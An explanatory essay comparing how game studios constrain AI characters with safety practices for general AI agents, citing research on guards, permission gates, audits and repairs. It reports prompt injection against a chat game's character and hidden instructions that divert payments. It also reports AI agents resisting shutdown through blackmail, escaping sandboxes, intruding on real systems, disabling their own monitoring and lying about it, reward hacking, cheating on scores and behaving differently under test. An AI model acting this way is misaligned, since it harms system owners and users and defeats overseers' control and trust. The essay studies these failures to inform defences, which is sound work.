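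Moving the game's facts out of the model would have prevented unearned gifts in *Where Winds Meet*, but it would not have stopped Vader from swearing. Offensive speech is the biggest gap in this approach. The game records whether a player has opened a chest, but not whether a sentence is insulting, which can depend on the previous ten sentences.

### When the conversation is the game

*RyzaChat: AI*, a mobile game from the Japanese company SpiralAI, shows how difficult this gap is to close. The game was released in Japan in August 2026 and lets players chat with Ryza, the heroine of the *Atelier Ryza* role-playing games. Conversation is the main attraction, so the developer can't reduce the model's role without changing the product.

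The game has three layers of protection, as Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI chatbot game developer to place restrictions on user inputs*, explains:

1. A "Game Master" AI breaks down the player's message and removes inappropriate words before passing it on.
2. The AI that plays Ryza has instructions to avoid subjects unrelated to her or the game's setting.
3. The game removes a finished reply if it contains inappropriate expressions.

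The game also keeps inappropriate content out of Ryza's memory, so one bad exchange can't influence later ones.

Players got around these layers anyway. In late August, SpiralAI confirmed cases of prompt injection, messages written to make a model ignore its restrictions. Ryza had given replies that were explicit, harmful or out of character. According to Zotomayor (2026), in *Atelier Ryza AI Chat RPG devs issue warning against players*, the company first responded by reminding players that its terms of service prohibited prompt injection. It also said it would take action with the authorities in serious cases.

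A month later, the company announced that an October update would limit what players could type. It was also considering capping message length. An input limit applies to every player, while a warning in the terms of service works only on those who care about it. Honest players may also notice the limit, since the game is about free conversation.

Adding more filters helps less than their individual miss rates suggest, because filters tend to fail on the same messages. A message worded to hide its purpose from one filter may well get past the next. If three filters each missed one bad exchange in 20 and failed independently, only one in 8,000 would get past all three, so the real share is probably higher.

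People have also been posting altered or forged screenshots of the game, which no filter on SpiralAI's own model can prevent. A forged reply is as embarrassing for the company as a real one when people see only the screenshot, and SpiralAI has begun asking online platforms to remove these images.

A studio can control exactly what a character says by fixing the lines before release. Mian and colleagues describe a system in which a language model writes several versions of each line during development, in different emotional tones, and a simple program chooses among them during play. The studio can read every line in advance, as it would a human writer's script. The character's tone can still change in response to players, but the character can't answer a question that nobody anticipated.

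### Are these characters worth the trouble?

The best argument for characters run by language models is that many people enjoy talking to them. *Where Winds Meet* had about 190,000 people playing at once on the PC store Steam when PC Gamer reported on its chatbots. In *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature*, De Meo praises players' funny conversations with the chatbots, and Gamepressure notes that nearly 80% of the game's early Steam ratings were positive.

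Judging by these numbers, the chatbots didn't keep a large audience away, which is useful information for a studio considering them. The numbers don't show that the chatbots attracted the players. The game is free, large and polished, and most players regard the AI as a minor grievance, according to GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests*.

They also offer variety that no script could match, because no writer would prepare a line for every object in *Fortnite* and every remark a player might make about it. While standing near a Jeep, Vader once asked a player whether the Jeep was proving less inspiring than expected. When the player said yes, he recommended the Force instead.

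Many writers doubt that this variety is worth having. Meghna Jayanth, a narrative designer on *80 Days*, said an early Nvidia demonstration of a talking shopkeeper was boring and showed a misunderstanding of creative work. Rami Ismail, a game consultant, objected that generated dialogue would make characters say more without making them more interesting. Kotaku's reviewer liked the idea of talking to characters in ordinary language but would not give up well-written characters for it.

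Youtini's *Fortnite Lets Darth Vader Talk to You with AI* reports that the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, objected as well, filing a labor complaint over Vader's voice that said the company had replaced performers' work with AI without notice or bargaining. Large casts are possible without AI voices. Playground Games used about 100 actors to voice more than 1,000 characters in *Fable*, according to GamingBolt's *Fable Studio Did Not Use Generative AI to Voice its NPCs*.

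More than half of game developers think generative AI has a negative effect on the industry (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*). That figure covers every use of the technology, including writing code and making art, so it doesn't measure opinion about talking characters.

The most practical objection is that these characters are hard to test. Mian and colleagues point out that the same character can give different answers to the same question, and that small changes in the surrounding text can alter a reply even when the developer has turned off the model's randomness. A tester who hears a good answer therefore can't be sure players will hear it. Studios also need an age rating, and no studio can promise a rating board that a character who can say almost anything will never say something unsuitable for children. If the supplier retires the model,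 the studio has to test every character again with the replacement.

Delay and cost limit where studios can use these characters. In the research that Mian and colleagues reviewed, replies from large models on remote servers took 2.6 to 15 seconds, too slow for a guard who has to shout a warning. If a million daily players each exchanged 50 messages with characters, the game would need 50 million replies a day. Smaller models can answer faster and more cheaply, but one project found that its small model couldn't give characters distinct enough personalities.

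### Voice-controlled teammates and characters made by players

Ubisoft's *Teammates*, a short experimental shooter, gives language-model characters more to do (Ubisoft, 2025). Players direct two armed companions, Sofia and Pablo, by voice. In an early scene, the player has no weapon and must tell the companions where to take cover and whom to attack. A third character, an assistant named Jaspar, can point out enemies, change settings and pause the game.

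Virginie Mosser, the project's narrative director, writes the characters' personalities and backgrounds and sets limits on their improvisation, which she calls "fences". Ubisoft had tested the game with a few hundred players in a closed trial, a much less demanding test than Vader faced with *Fortnite*'s audience.

Krafton, the company behind the shooter *PUBG*, has put an AI teammate called *PUBG Ally* into live play. AI and Games Conference's *From NPCs to Teammates* (2026) lists a November talk on the design of *PUBG Ally*, which talks, coordinates and acts alongside players during a match. Speed and accuracy matter more for a teammate than for a character who only chats, because a teammate that misunderstands an order can lose the match for its player.

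Since July 30, 2026, Epic Games has let outside creators publish their own *Fortnite* games with language-model characters (Epic Games, *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30*, 2026). Epic also provided voices and personalities for 36 existing characters, based on recordings by actors who had agreed to this use, and said it would lock some of them so that creators couldn't change them.

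Creators can write anything into a role description, so Epic needs rules for them as well as for players. It forbids characters that give medical or mental health guidance or play a romantic partner, and creators who try to bypass the safety systems can lose their accounts. Epic also erases each character's conversation after every round, so one player's manipulation doesn't carry over into the next round.

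Epic has also replaced Google's model with models it runs itself, according to Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. When a player reports a character, Epic receives a text log of the conversation and uses it to improve the safeguards. It stores no other transcripts, which protects players' privacy but prevents Epic from later searching for bad conversations that nobody reported.

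## Which studio practices work for general AI agents?

A studio can let a talking guard control a gate through a single yes-or-no field, which ordinary code reads to decide whether to open it. Developers of general agents can't restrict output that much, because their customers want software that books flights, moves money or drives a robot. Four studio practices still have close counterparts in general agent development, but only one of those counterparts clearly came from games.

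| Studio practice | Counterpart for general agents | Where the counterpart came from |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit decision structures, such as behavior trees | Guard conditions around an agent's actions | Games, by way of robotics |
| Limits outside the character's own code | Permissions, caps and protected records | Computer security |
| Searching for exploits before release | Outside testers and automated audits | Security testing |
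| Repairing a known fault | Retraining against a measured failure | Debugging and machine learning |

### Behavior trees in robotics

*Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) traces behavior trees to the game industry, where developers wanted to build, test and reuse parts of a character separately. Robot builders wanted the same thing. The book also borrows "styles" from *Halo 2*, which switch off chosen behaviors. In its example, a burglar whose Escape behavior is switched off fights until he loses.

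A robot can wreck itself or hurt someone, so the book adds something a studio seldom needs, a proof. It concerns a tree with a safety branch and a task branch. On every update the program checks the safety branch first, and the task branch gets its turn only if the safety branch reports success. Let *x* be the robot's state, meaning the numbers that describe its situation, such as its position and battery level. Let *f*(*x*) be the state after the task branch has acted for one update. The robot never enters a forbidden set of states if it starts in a suitable region and three conditions hold:

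1. From anywhere in that region, the safety branch reaches success within a limited time and avoids the forbidden states on the way.
2. The region surrounds the success states with a margin at least *d* wide.
3. The task branch always changes the state by less than *d* in one update, so ‖*x* − *f*(*x*)‖ < *d*.

The first condition keeps the robot out of unsafe states while the safety branch runs. While the task branch runs, any step out of the success states is shorter than *d*, so the robot lands in the margin and the safety branch takes over at the next update.

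In the book's example, the forbidden state is an empty battery and *d* is 5. The robot can be at most 100 units from its charger. The safety branch takes over when the battery is at 20% or less, and the drive back uses 0.1% per unit. This is the worst case:

| Moment | Distance from charger | Battery |
|---|---|---|
| The task branch begins its last step | 100 | Just above 20% |
| That step ends | 100 | Just above 15% |
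| The robot reaches the charger | 0 | Just above 5% |
| The task branch gets control back | 0 | 100% |

The robot stays at the charger until the battery is full. If it left at 21%, it would soon have to go back, which is the dithering Isla wanted to keep out of *Halo 2*.

The guarantee no longer holds if an assumption is false. If the robot could wander 200 units away, the last 15% of its battery would carry it only 150 units. If one step of the task could use 15% of the battery, the robot might start home with 5%, enough for 50 units. The example also assumes an accurate battery gauge, a working charger and a clear way home. Colledanchise and Ögren admit that real actions, such as a humanoid robot's grasp, are less reliable than their analysis assumes.

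However, the proof requires only that the task branch take small steps, so the branch can perform poorly or be a trained neural network that nobody can interpret. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) restates the result for such networks. Researchers can also verify these trees formally. In *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022), a robot may step toward a wall only while it is at least 5 meters away, and a formal proof shows that the safety condition holds in every state the tree can reach.

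### A language model in charge of a robot

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model run a four-legged Spot robot but wraps each of the robot's physical skills in a behavior tree. The model picks a skill, such as driving to an object or photographing it. The tree checks its guard conditions before the skill starts and again on every update. The model can't edit or switch off these conditions.

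The researchers tested the guards with a simulated low battery. At 9% charge, the tree blocked a drive from starting, and the model reported the problem and abandoned the task. When the charge fell to 5% during a drive, the tree stopped the robot and made it sit down. Across nine interventions on a moving robot, the commanded speed reached zero a median of 19 milliseconds after the software accepted the stop. The model took 3.2 to 3.9 seconds to choose its next action, which is far too slow for an emergency stop.

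Nine interventions are a small sample. The guards also don't ensure that the robot does its job well. It completed 11 of 15 trials. In one task it photographed the right display but misread the clock on it and reported the wrong time, and none of the guards checked whether reports were accurate.

The team also compared its design with simpler agents on 161 tasks in a text-only simulation. With a small model of 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the full design succeeded in 51.6% of attempts, compared with 41.4% for the best standard step-by-step agent. The lead shrank to 5 percentage points at 9 billion parameters and vanished at 27 billion. These differences came mainly from giving the model a structured way to issue commands and telling it why an action had failed. They are not evidence that the guards work, because the simpler agents had the same guards. When the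 researchers reduced the explanation of a failure to the skill's name and status, success fell by 2 to 6 points. Ubisoft's programmers had logged the same kind of information about their planner, but for their own use, not the characters'.

### Checking an action before it happens

A robot's state changes gradually, but a single command from a software agent can delete a customer's records. No safety margin can prevent such a sudden change, so the check has to come before the action. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes a simple format for these checks, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. For example, a rule could trigger when a household robot is about to pick something up, check whether the object is fragile and, if it is, ask the user to confirm.

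Much of the evidence for such rules comes from τ²-bench, a test in which agents receive a written policy and handle customer service for a simulated airline or shop. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic-economy bookings, for example, but the booking tool will still make the change if the agent calls it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that in 78% of a cheap agent's failures on the airline tasks, the records ended up wrong and no tool raised an error. Fixed gates that block forbidden calls raised the success rate of the stronger GPT-5.2 from 61.2% to 71.6%. That comparison was run only five times, and the paper calls it suggestive.

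Somebody has to write the gates, which is slow work for a long policy. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model draft the rules from the policy document and used ordinary code to check the drafts and enforce the result. They counted the calls that changed records:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
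| Calls that followed it | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Share that broke it | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |

The gate removed most violations, while the number of permitted changes stayed about the same at the airline and rose at the shop. The airline's starting figure is debatable, because a more lenient reading of the customer confirmation rule lowers it to 36.8%.

Sensible policies easily became bad rules in the drafts. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could get past it. Isla had warned of the same problem in *Halo 2*, where a careless style could leave a character with nothing to do. Mechanical checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline's draft rules and 13% of the shop's. Another rule, written for a practice domain, was well formed but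 refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in runs that had succeeded without it. The researchers caught it by replaying old transcripts.

How much a gate helps depends on what the agent gets wrong. A gate can't help an agent that stays within the policy but books the wrong flight. In one comparison in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a gate raised success from 39% to 54% and cut the share of episodes with wrongful actions by 19 percentage points, to 35%. In another, success rose only from 73% to 75.5%. The paper attributes the difference to the mistakes the agents made, not to the gate.

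### Permissions, caps and protected records

Permission systems for AI agents draw little from games. Yu and colleagues trace theirs to older principles of computer security: check every access, keep the mechanism simple enough to verify, and give each component the least privilege it needs. Orkin's rat, which could not attack because nobody had given it an attack action, is an example of least privilege. Game developers and security engineers worked on different problems and settled on similar rules, which is some reason to trust those rules.

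Yu and colleagues tested their gate on a simulated bank from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a bill, and tries to get money sent to his own account. Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, an existing defense in which a language model uses the user's request to write permissions for each task.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
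|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic version | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

Most of Progent's failures came from requests like "pay the bill, like last month". The request doesn't name an account, so the permissions could not specify the right one and allowed a payment to the attacker's account. The NOMOS rule came from the bank's policy and allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in past transactions. The gate takes these facts from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements. A game gets the same protection when it looks up the chest in its own records.

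The rule still has gaps. The policy permits payments to anyone already in the transaction history, and in 8 of 288 attacks the agent diverted a payment to such a recipient. The gate also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. The test included only 16 ordinary tasks, so the 8-point difference between the two defenses in the last column could be chance.

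Caps limit how much an agent can do in total, much as an attack budget limits how many enemies can strike at once. Hübel and colleagues tested an optional program that stopped an agent when it kept repeating itself, produced 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) or called the model 128 times. With the smallest model, the program cut the output of unusually long episodes, measured at the 99th percentile, from 20,900 tokens to 13,400, while the success rate barely changed, from 51.6% to 50.7%. So a cap on computing can shorten the longest episodes with little effect on success. This result doesn't show that a cap on money would prevent harm, because one payment to the wrong account may be under the limit.

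Records need protection when an agent could benefit from changing them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents compete to find better ways of training other models, which gave the agents a score to maximize. The operating system denied them access to one set of test data. Each agent had to describe its method before it saw any results, and the system then locked the description so that the agent couldn't change it afterwards. Each approval covered one exact version of the code, so any edit required a new one.

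A monitoring program then searched the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a better score through random variation. Returning the same score for an unchanged model would probably remove the incentive, as storing the random seed did for reloading battles in *Civilization 3*. Eight attempts involved misleading the program that approved the methods, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. Resubmission was the only kind of cheating that ever worked, and it produced just one top-three place on a leaderboard. The count covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

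### Audits before release

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, searches for situations in which a language model behaves badly, much as EA's learning agents search for shots that beat a goalie. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary words. An auditor model then plays the users, invents the tools and their results, and talks to the model under test. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach, as a game tester reloads a save. A judge model scores the transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones.

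The first trial covered 14 models and 111 scenarios. Some models, working as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report their employer for wrongdoing. A few did so even when the supposed offense was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Few people would think to write a scripted check for that behavior.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It says the UK's AI Security Institute also made Petri a major part of its tests for models that might sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will accept the results as neutral. A game publisher has less need to show that its tests are neutral, because its customers can judge the game for themselves.

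Like a clean playtest, an audit that finds no bad behavior can still miss rare failures. By January 2026 the audit tool had 181 scenarios, and each model went through them twice, producing 362 transcripts per model. If a behavior appears in none of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/362, or one in 121 similar conversations. At a million such conversations a day, that rate would mean more than 8,000 cases daily. The rate in ordinary use may be far lower, because the scenarios deliberately provoke bad behavior. But only some of the scenarios test for any one behavior, so the bound for that behavior is weaker.

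Unlike a hockey goalie, many language models can recognize a test and behave better during it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two countermeasures. A program rejects implausible moves by the auditor before the tested model sees them, and researchers rewrote the scenarios to include more realistic detail. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%, but the researchers could count only the cases in which a model stated its suspicion. The extra realism also made some temptations so inconspicuous that models missed them, so a good result could mean that the model never noticed the opportunity to misbehave. A later add-on runs the tests with the instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

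Auditors can test their methods by planting a fault, as Maniar and Banatt did with their 48 quests. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to openly sabotage the company, but a model that hid its intentions would be a harder test.

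### Asking the same question again

Audits of this kind look for bad intentions, but an agent can also fail because it is unreliable at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%. Given several chances at each group, the same five models could solve every group, so they had the ability but used it inconsistently.

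The questions make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because each group was developed from a question that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. Kelly and colleagues also tested only single answers, not long tasks with tools, where small error rates matter more. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

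The result supports repeating a check after every change and trying the same thing in different ways, as game testers already do. A developer who asks an agent each question only once, in one wording, can miss a fault, just as the testing bot Wuji did when it used an item only from the inventory.

### Repairing a fault that someone can measure

After an audit finds a failure, a developer has to change the model, which has no single score or tag to correct. Chen and colleagues tested how much of this work AI agents could do. They chose ten failures that already had tests, including deception, flattery, made-up claims and reward hacking, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and built on whichever scored best.

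The scoring blocked some obvious shortcuts. Each failure had three to five tests, and a method's score was the geometric mean of its progress on them. Suppose one method closes 90%, 30% and 0% of the gap to a perfect result on three tests, and another closes 40% on each. Both average 40%, but their geometric means are 0% and 40%. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

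The leading methods improved results on all ten failures in another test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for follow-up still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced the bad behavior in nearly all the Petri audits. When the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the ideas of experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, the result shows that an inexpensive, persistent search can find good repairs when there is a test to identify them.

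The researchers also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Because fixing one failure can make another worse, the researchers had all ten failures repaired together and rejected any method that significantly worsened any of them. A similar check could have helped the designer who raised the guard's caution and changed how the guard reacted to a falling crate.

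All of this depends on a test that recognizes the failure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI agents could produce badly misleading evidence of safety, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to judge. They also did not check whether their repairs survive extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

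## Which studio practices fail outside games, and why?

Chen and colleagues could compare repairs because every failure they chose came with a test. Game studios have five more advantages that they rarely need to think about. Designers decide everything a character can do, and they test the character in the same world that customers will play in. A failure does little harm. A repair usually changes only what the programmer meant to change, and players judge a character by how it looks. Developers of general agents can't count on any of these advantages, so studio practices that depend on them may stop working.

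### A closed world

The castle guard can't start a fire once the designer has removed Burn Obstacle, because the game has no rule for any other method, such as rubbing two sticks together. This is why removing a capability was a dependable repair in *Oblivion*.

A general agent may also have a short list of actions, but one of them is often a tool for running commands. Removing its tool for deleting files achieves little if it can write a program that deletes them. Nobody could review every command it might write, just as no studio can test every message a player might send to a talking character. A command's effect also depends on what the computer can access, which may change even when the agent doesn't.

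*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises, built by an Anthropic partner company, in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a piece of secret text. The testers told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

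Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. When one approach failed, Mythos 5 looked for another, as the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* did when a player held a door shut. But the soldiers could only use doors and windows that a level designer had built.

A game character also has no action that changes its own limits. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring in two incidents, and that one agent had falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

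A developer can try to close the world again by running the agent in a sandbox, an area cut off from other systems. Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended. To find out whether its models respect such boundaries, the company gave them simulated coding tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of the sandbox:

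| Model | Runs with an escape attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

The newer models did much better, but a sandbox only suits tasks that don't require access to outside systems. An agent that books flights, for example, can't work in one because it has to reach the airline.

When an agent needs outside access, something has to judge each action as the agent proposes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions before they run. Anthropic tested the classifier on the records of three incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow.

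A navigation mesh doesn't have this weakness, because its output doesn't depend on why a guard might want to cross the roof. A classifier has to interpret the situation and can get it wrong. Anthropic's newer monitors, built specifically to detect sandbox escapes, caught the behavior reliably, but the next type of failure may look different.

### Tests that match use

A guard in a game uses the same navigation mesh and rules during testing as in a customer's copy. It can't distinguish a tester from a customer, and its behavior tree has no condition that depends on the difference. Players may still surprise the studio, but the game world is the same in testing and after release.

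Tests of general agents usually take place in an imitation of the world, where an agent may behave differently than it would in the real one. Auditors already knew that models can recognize a test and behave better during it. In the incidents, however, some of the models mistook the real world for a test.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. The internal research model spent a long time checking and concluded that it had access to a full replica of the internet. It stopped its attack as soon as it recognized the error. But it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns of the episode, so the good outcome may have been luck.

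Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The company shared the fictional target's name, and the model could reach it from the exercise network.

Training may explain some of this. Models do much of their training in simulated environments, where they are right to conclude that nothing is real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model took reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and excused them by saying that the website or application was fake. Some of these tasks were faulty and had no available solution, so the model would, for example, make up data or guess passwords. Anthropic suspects that its models may now lean toward assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain, which would be a good assumption only for a character that never leaves its game.

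Anthropic's tests before release missed the problem because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic has since built one, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The program that runs the exercise actively tries to provoke bad behavior, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates.

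The newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they were right. This makes the result very hard to interpret. Suppose that an agent causes harm only when it takes its surroundings for a simulation, and then does so 40% of the time. If it recognizes 80% of tests as simulations, it will cause harm in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of them. Its record in real use depends on how often it makes the same judgment there:

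| Real situations it mistakes for simulations | Harm in tests | Harm in similar real situations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 32% | 2% |
| 50% | 32% | 20% |

The test result is the same in every row. To find the right row, the developer needs to know how often the agent mistakes reality for a simulation, and a simulated test can't measure that directly.

More realistic tests help. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in real use, and found that improving a model's results on them led to safer behavior after release. Anthropic is adding tests that run for thousands of turns, include tasks that are impossible as written, or involve several agents. Tests like these are best at catching failures that resemble past ones, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

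Developers can also use the record of a real incident like a saved game. They load it just before a harmful decision and let a different model take the next turn. Anthropic did this for three of the incidents and measured how often each model chose not to proceed. These are approximate figures:

| Model taking the turn | Mythos 5 incident | Research model incident | Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|---|
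| The model originally involved | 23% | Near 0% | 17% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 50% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% |

The recorded environment is real, which avoids one problem with simulated tests. But the new model starts from hours of another model's decisions and takes only one turn, so the figures don't show whether it would have reached the same situation on its own.

### Failures that cost little

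If the addicts kill the skooma merchant, the player can reload and find him alive. Blizzard ended the Corrupted Blood plague by restarting its servers and changing a rule about pets. Because failures are so easy to undo, studios can treat release as another round of testing, watching what players do and patching whatever goes wrong.

Patching faults after release works less well for general agents because a patch can't undo the harm already done. If an agent carries out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, it fails 100 times a day. If the developer takes six hours to notice and correct the fault, the agent will have failed about 25 times. Even a fix within 30 minutes, as fast as Epic's hotfix for Darth Vader's swearing, would come after about two failures. In a game, the 25 affected players can reload, but if an agent has published 25 people's medical records, a patch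 won't make those records private again.

The Mythos 5 incident followed this pattern. The repository removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. In another incident, Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company with a backup can restore deleted records, but it can't make copied data private again.

Developers may also take much longer than six hours to notice a problem. Players posted a clip of Vader swearing within 90 minutes, and a player who sees a broken character has good reason to complain. The owner of a computer may not know that an agent has broken in. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents in August 2026, although it had occurred in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found no others of similar or greater severity.

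Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on the company's models, warns that an action may be complete before monitoring identifies a concern. The guide tells developers to have someone compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes.

The best response is probably to start agents on tasks that people can reverse. For an office assistant, the tasks might look like this:

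| Task | If the agent gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Discard the draft |
| Edit a document that keeps old versions | Restore an old version |
| Pay a bill | Ask for the money back and hope |
| Send out a confidential file | No remedy |

The employer could let the agent do the first two tasks alone and require a person's approval for the others. OpenAI likewise advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

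Sorting tasks is harder than the table suggests, because whether an action is reversible can depend on what other people do. An agent can make a folder public and then hide it again, but somebody may have copied the contents in between. A good record with drafts is also weak evidence that an agent can handle payments, because writing acceptable letters doesn't show that it would notice a forged bill. Still, starting with reversible tasks lets an employer discover the agent's more common faults while they do little harm, which is how studios find most faults in their own agents.

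### Repairs that stay local

Bethesda could have made Shameer honest by raising his responsibility score by one point, without changing any other villager's behavior. Some fixes do have side effects, as the designer who raised the guard's caution found, but a programmer can calculate those effects from the formula.

Training a model to fix a fault changes weights that also affect the rest of its behavior. The fix may be too narrow, so the fault returns in slightly different circumstances, or it may change behavior that was working.

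Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give a well-measured example of a narrow repair. Earlier tests had put models into fictional ethical dilemmas, and some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers tried to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4. They generated about 10,000 examples similar to the tests, in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. They then measured the average rate of misbehavior on three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing people for crimes:

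| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The assistant resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant resists and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

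Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. This made the training a risky fix, because it stopped the misbehavior seen in the tests but left most of the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such cases, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

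Training on examples of the assistant giving advice worked better, even though the assistant never faced a dilemma of its own in them. The resulting model had the best overall result in an audit and needed only a small fraction of the training text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior on the tests was 19%.

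Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In their best version, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. The researchers think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. A model with a gap in its training does something its developers didn't choose, whereas a game guard whose planner has no recipe for a stolen key does nothing.

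A fault in one behavior can also spread to others during training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, learning to cheat on these tasks led to strong and consistent misbehavior of other kinds.

Other experiments have produced weaker effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to reward hack sabotaged oversight more often. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking showed no misalignment on the main test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that a model trained only by reinforcement learning sometimes found new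 hacks in new environments but did not become misaligned more broadly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute did produce some broader misalignment outside a company's production training.

How far the fault spreads therefore seems to depend on details of the training, and a fault that spreads can have serious consequences. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an earlier attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models in the comparison did.

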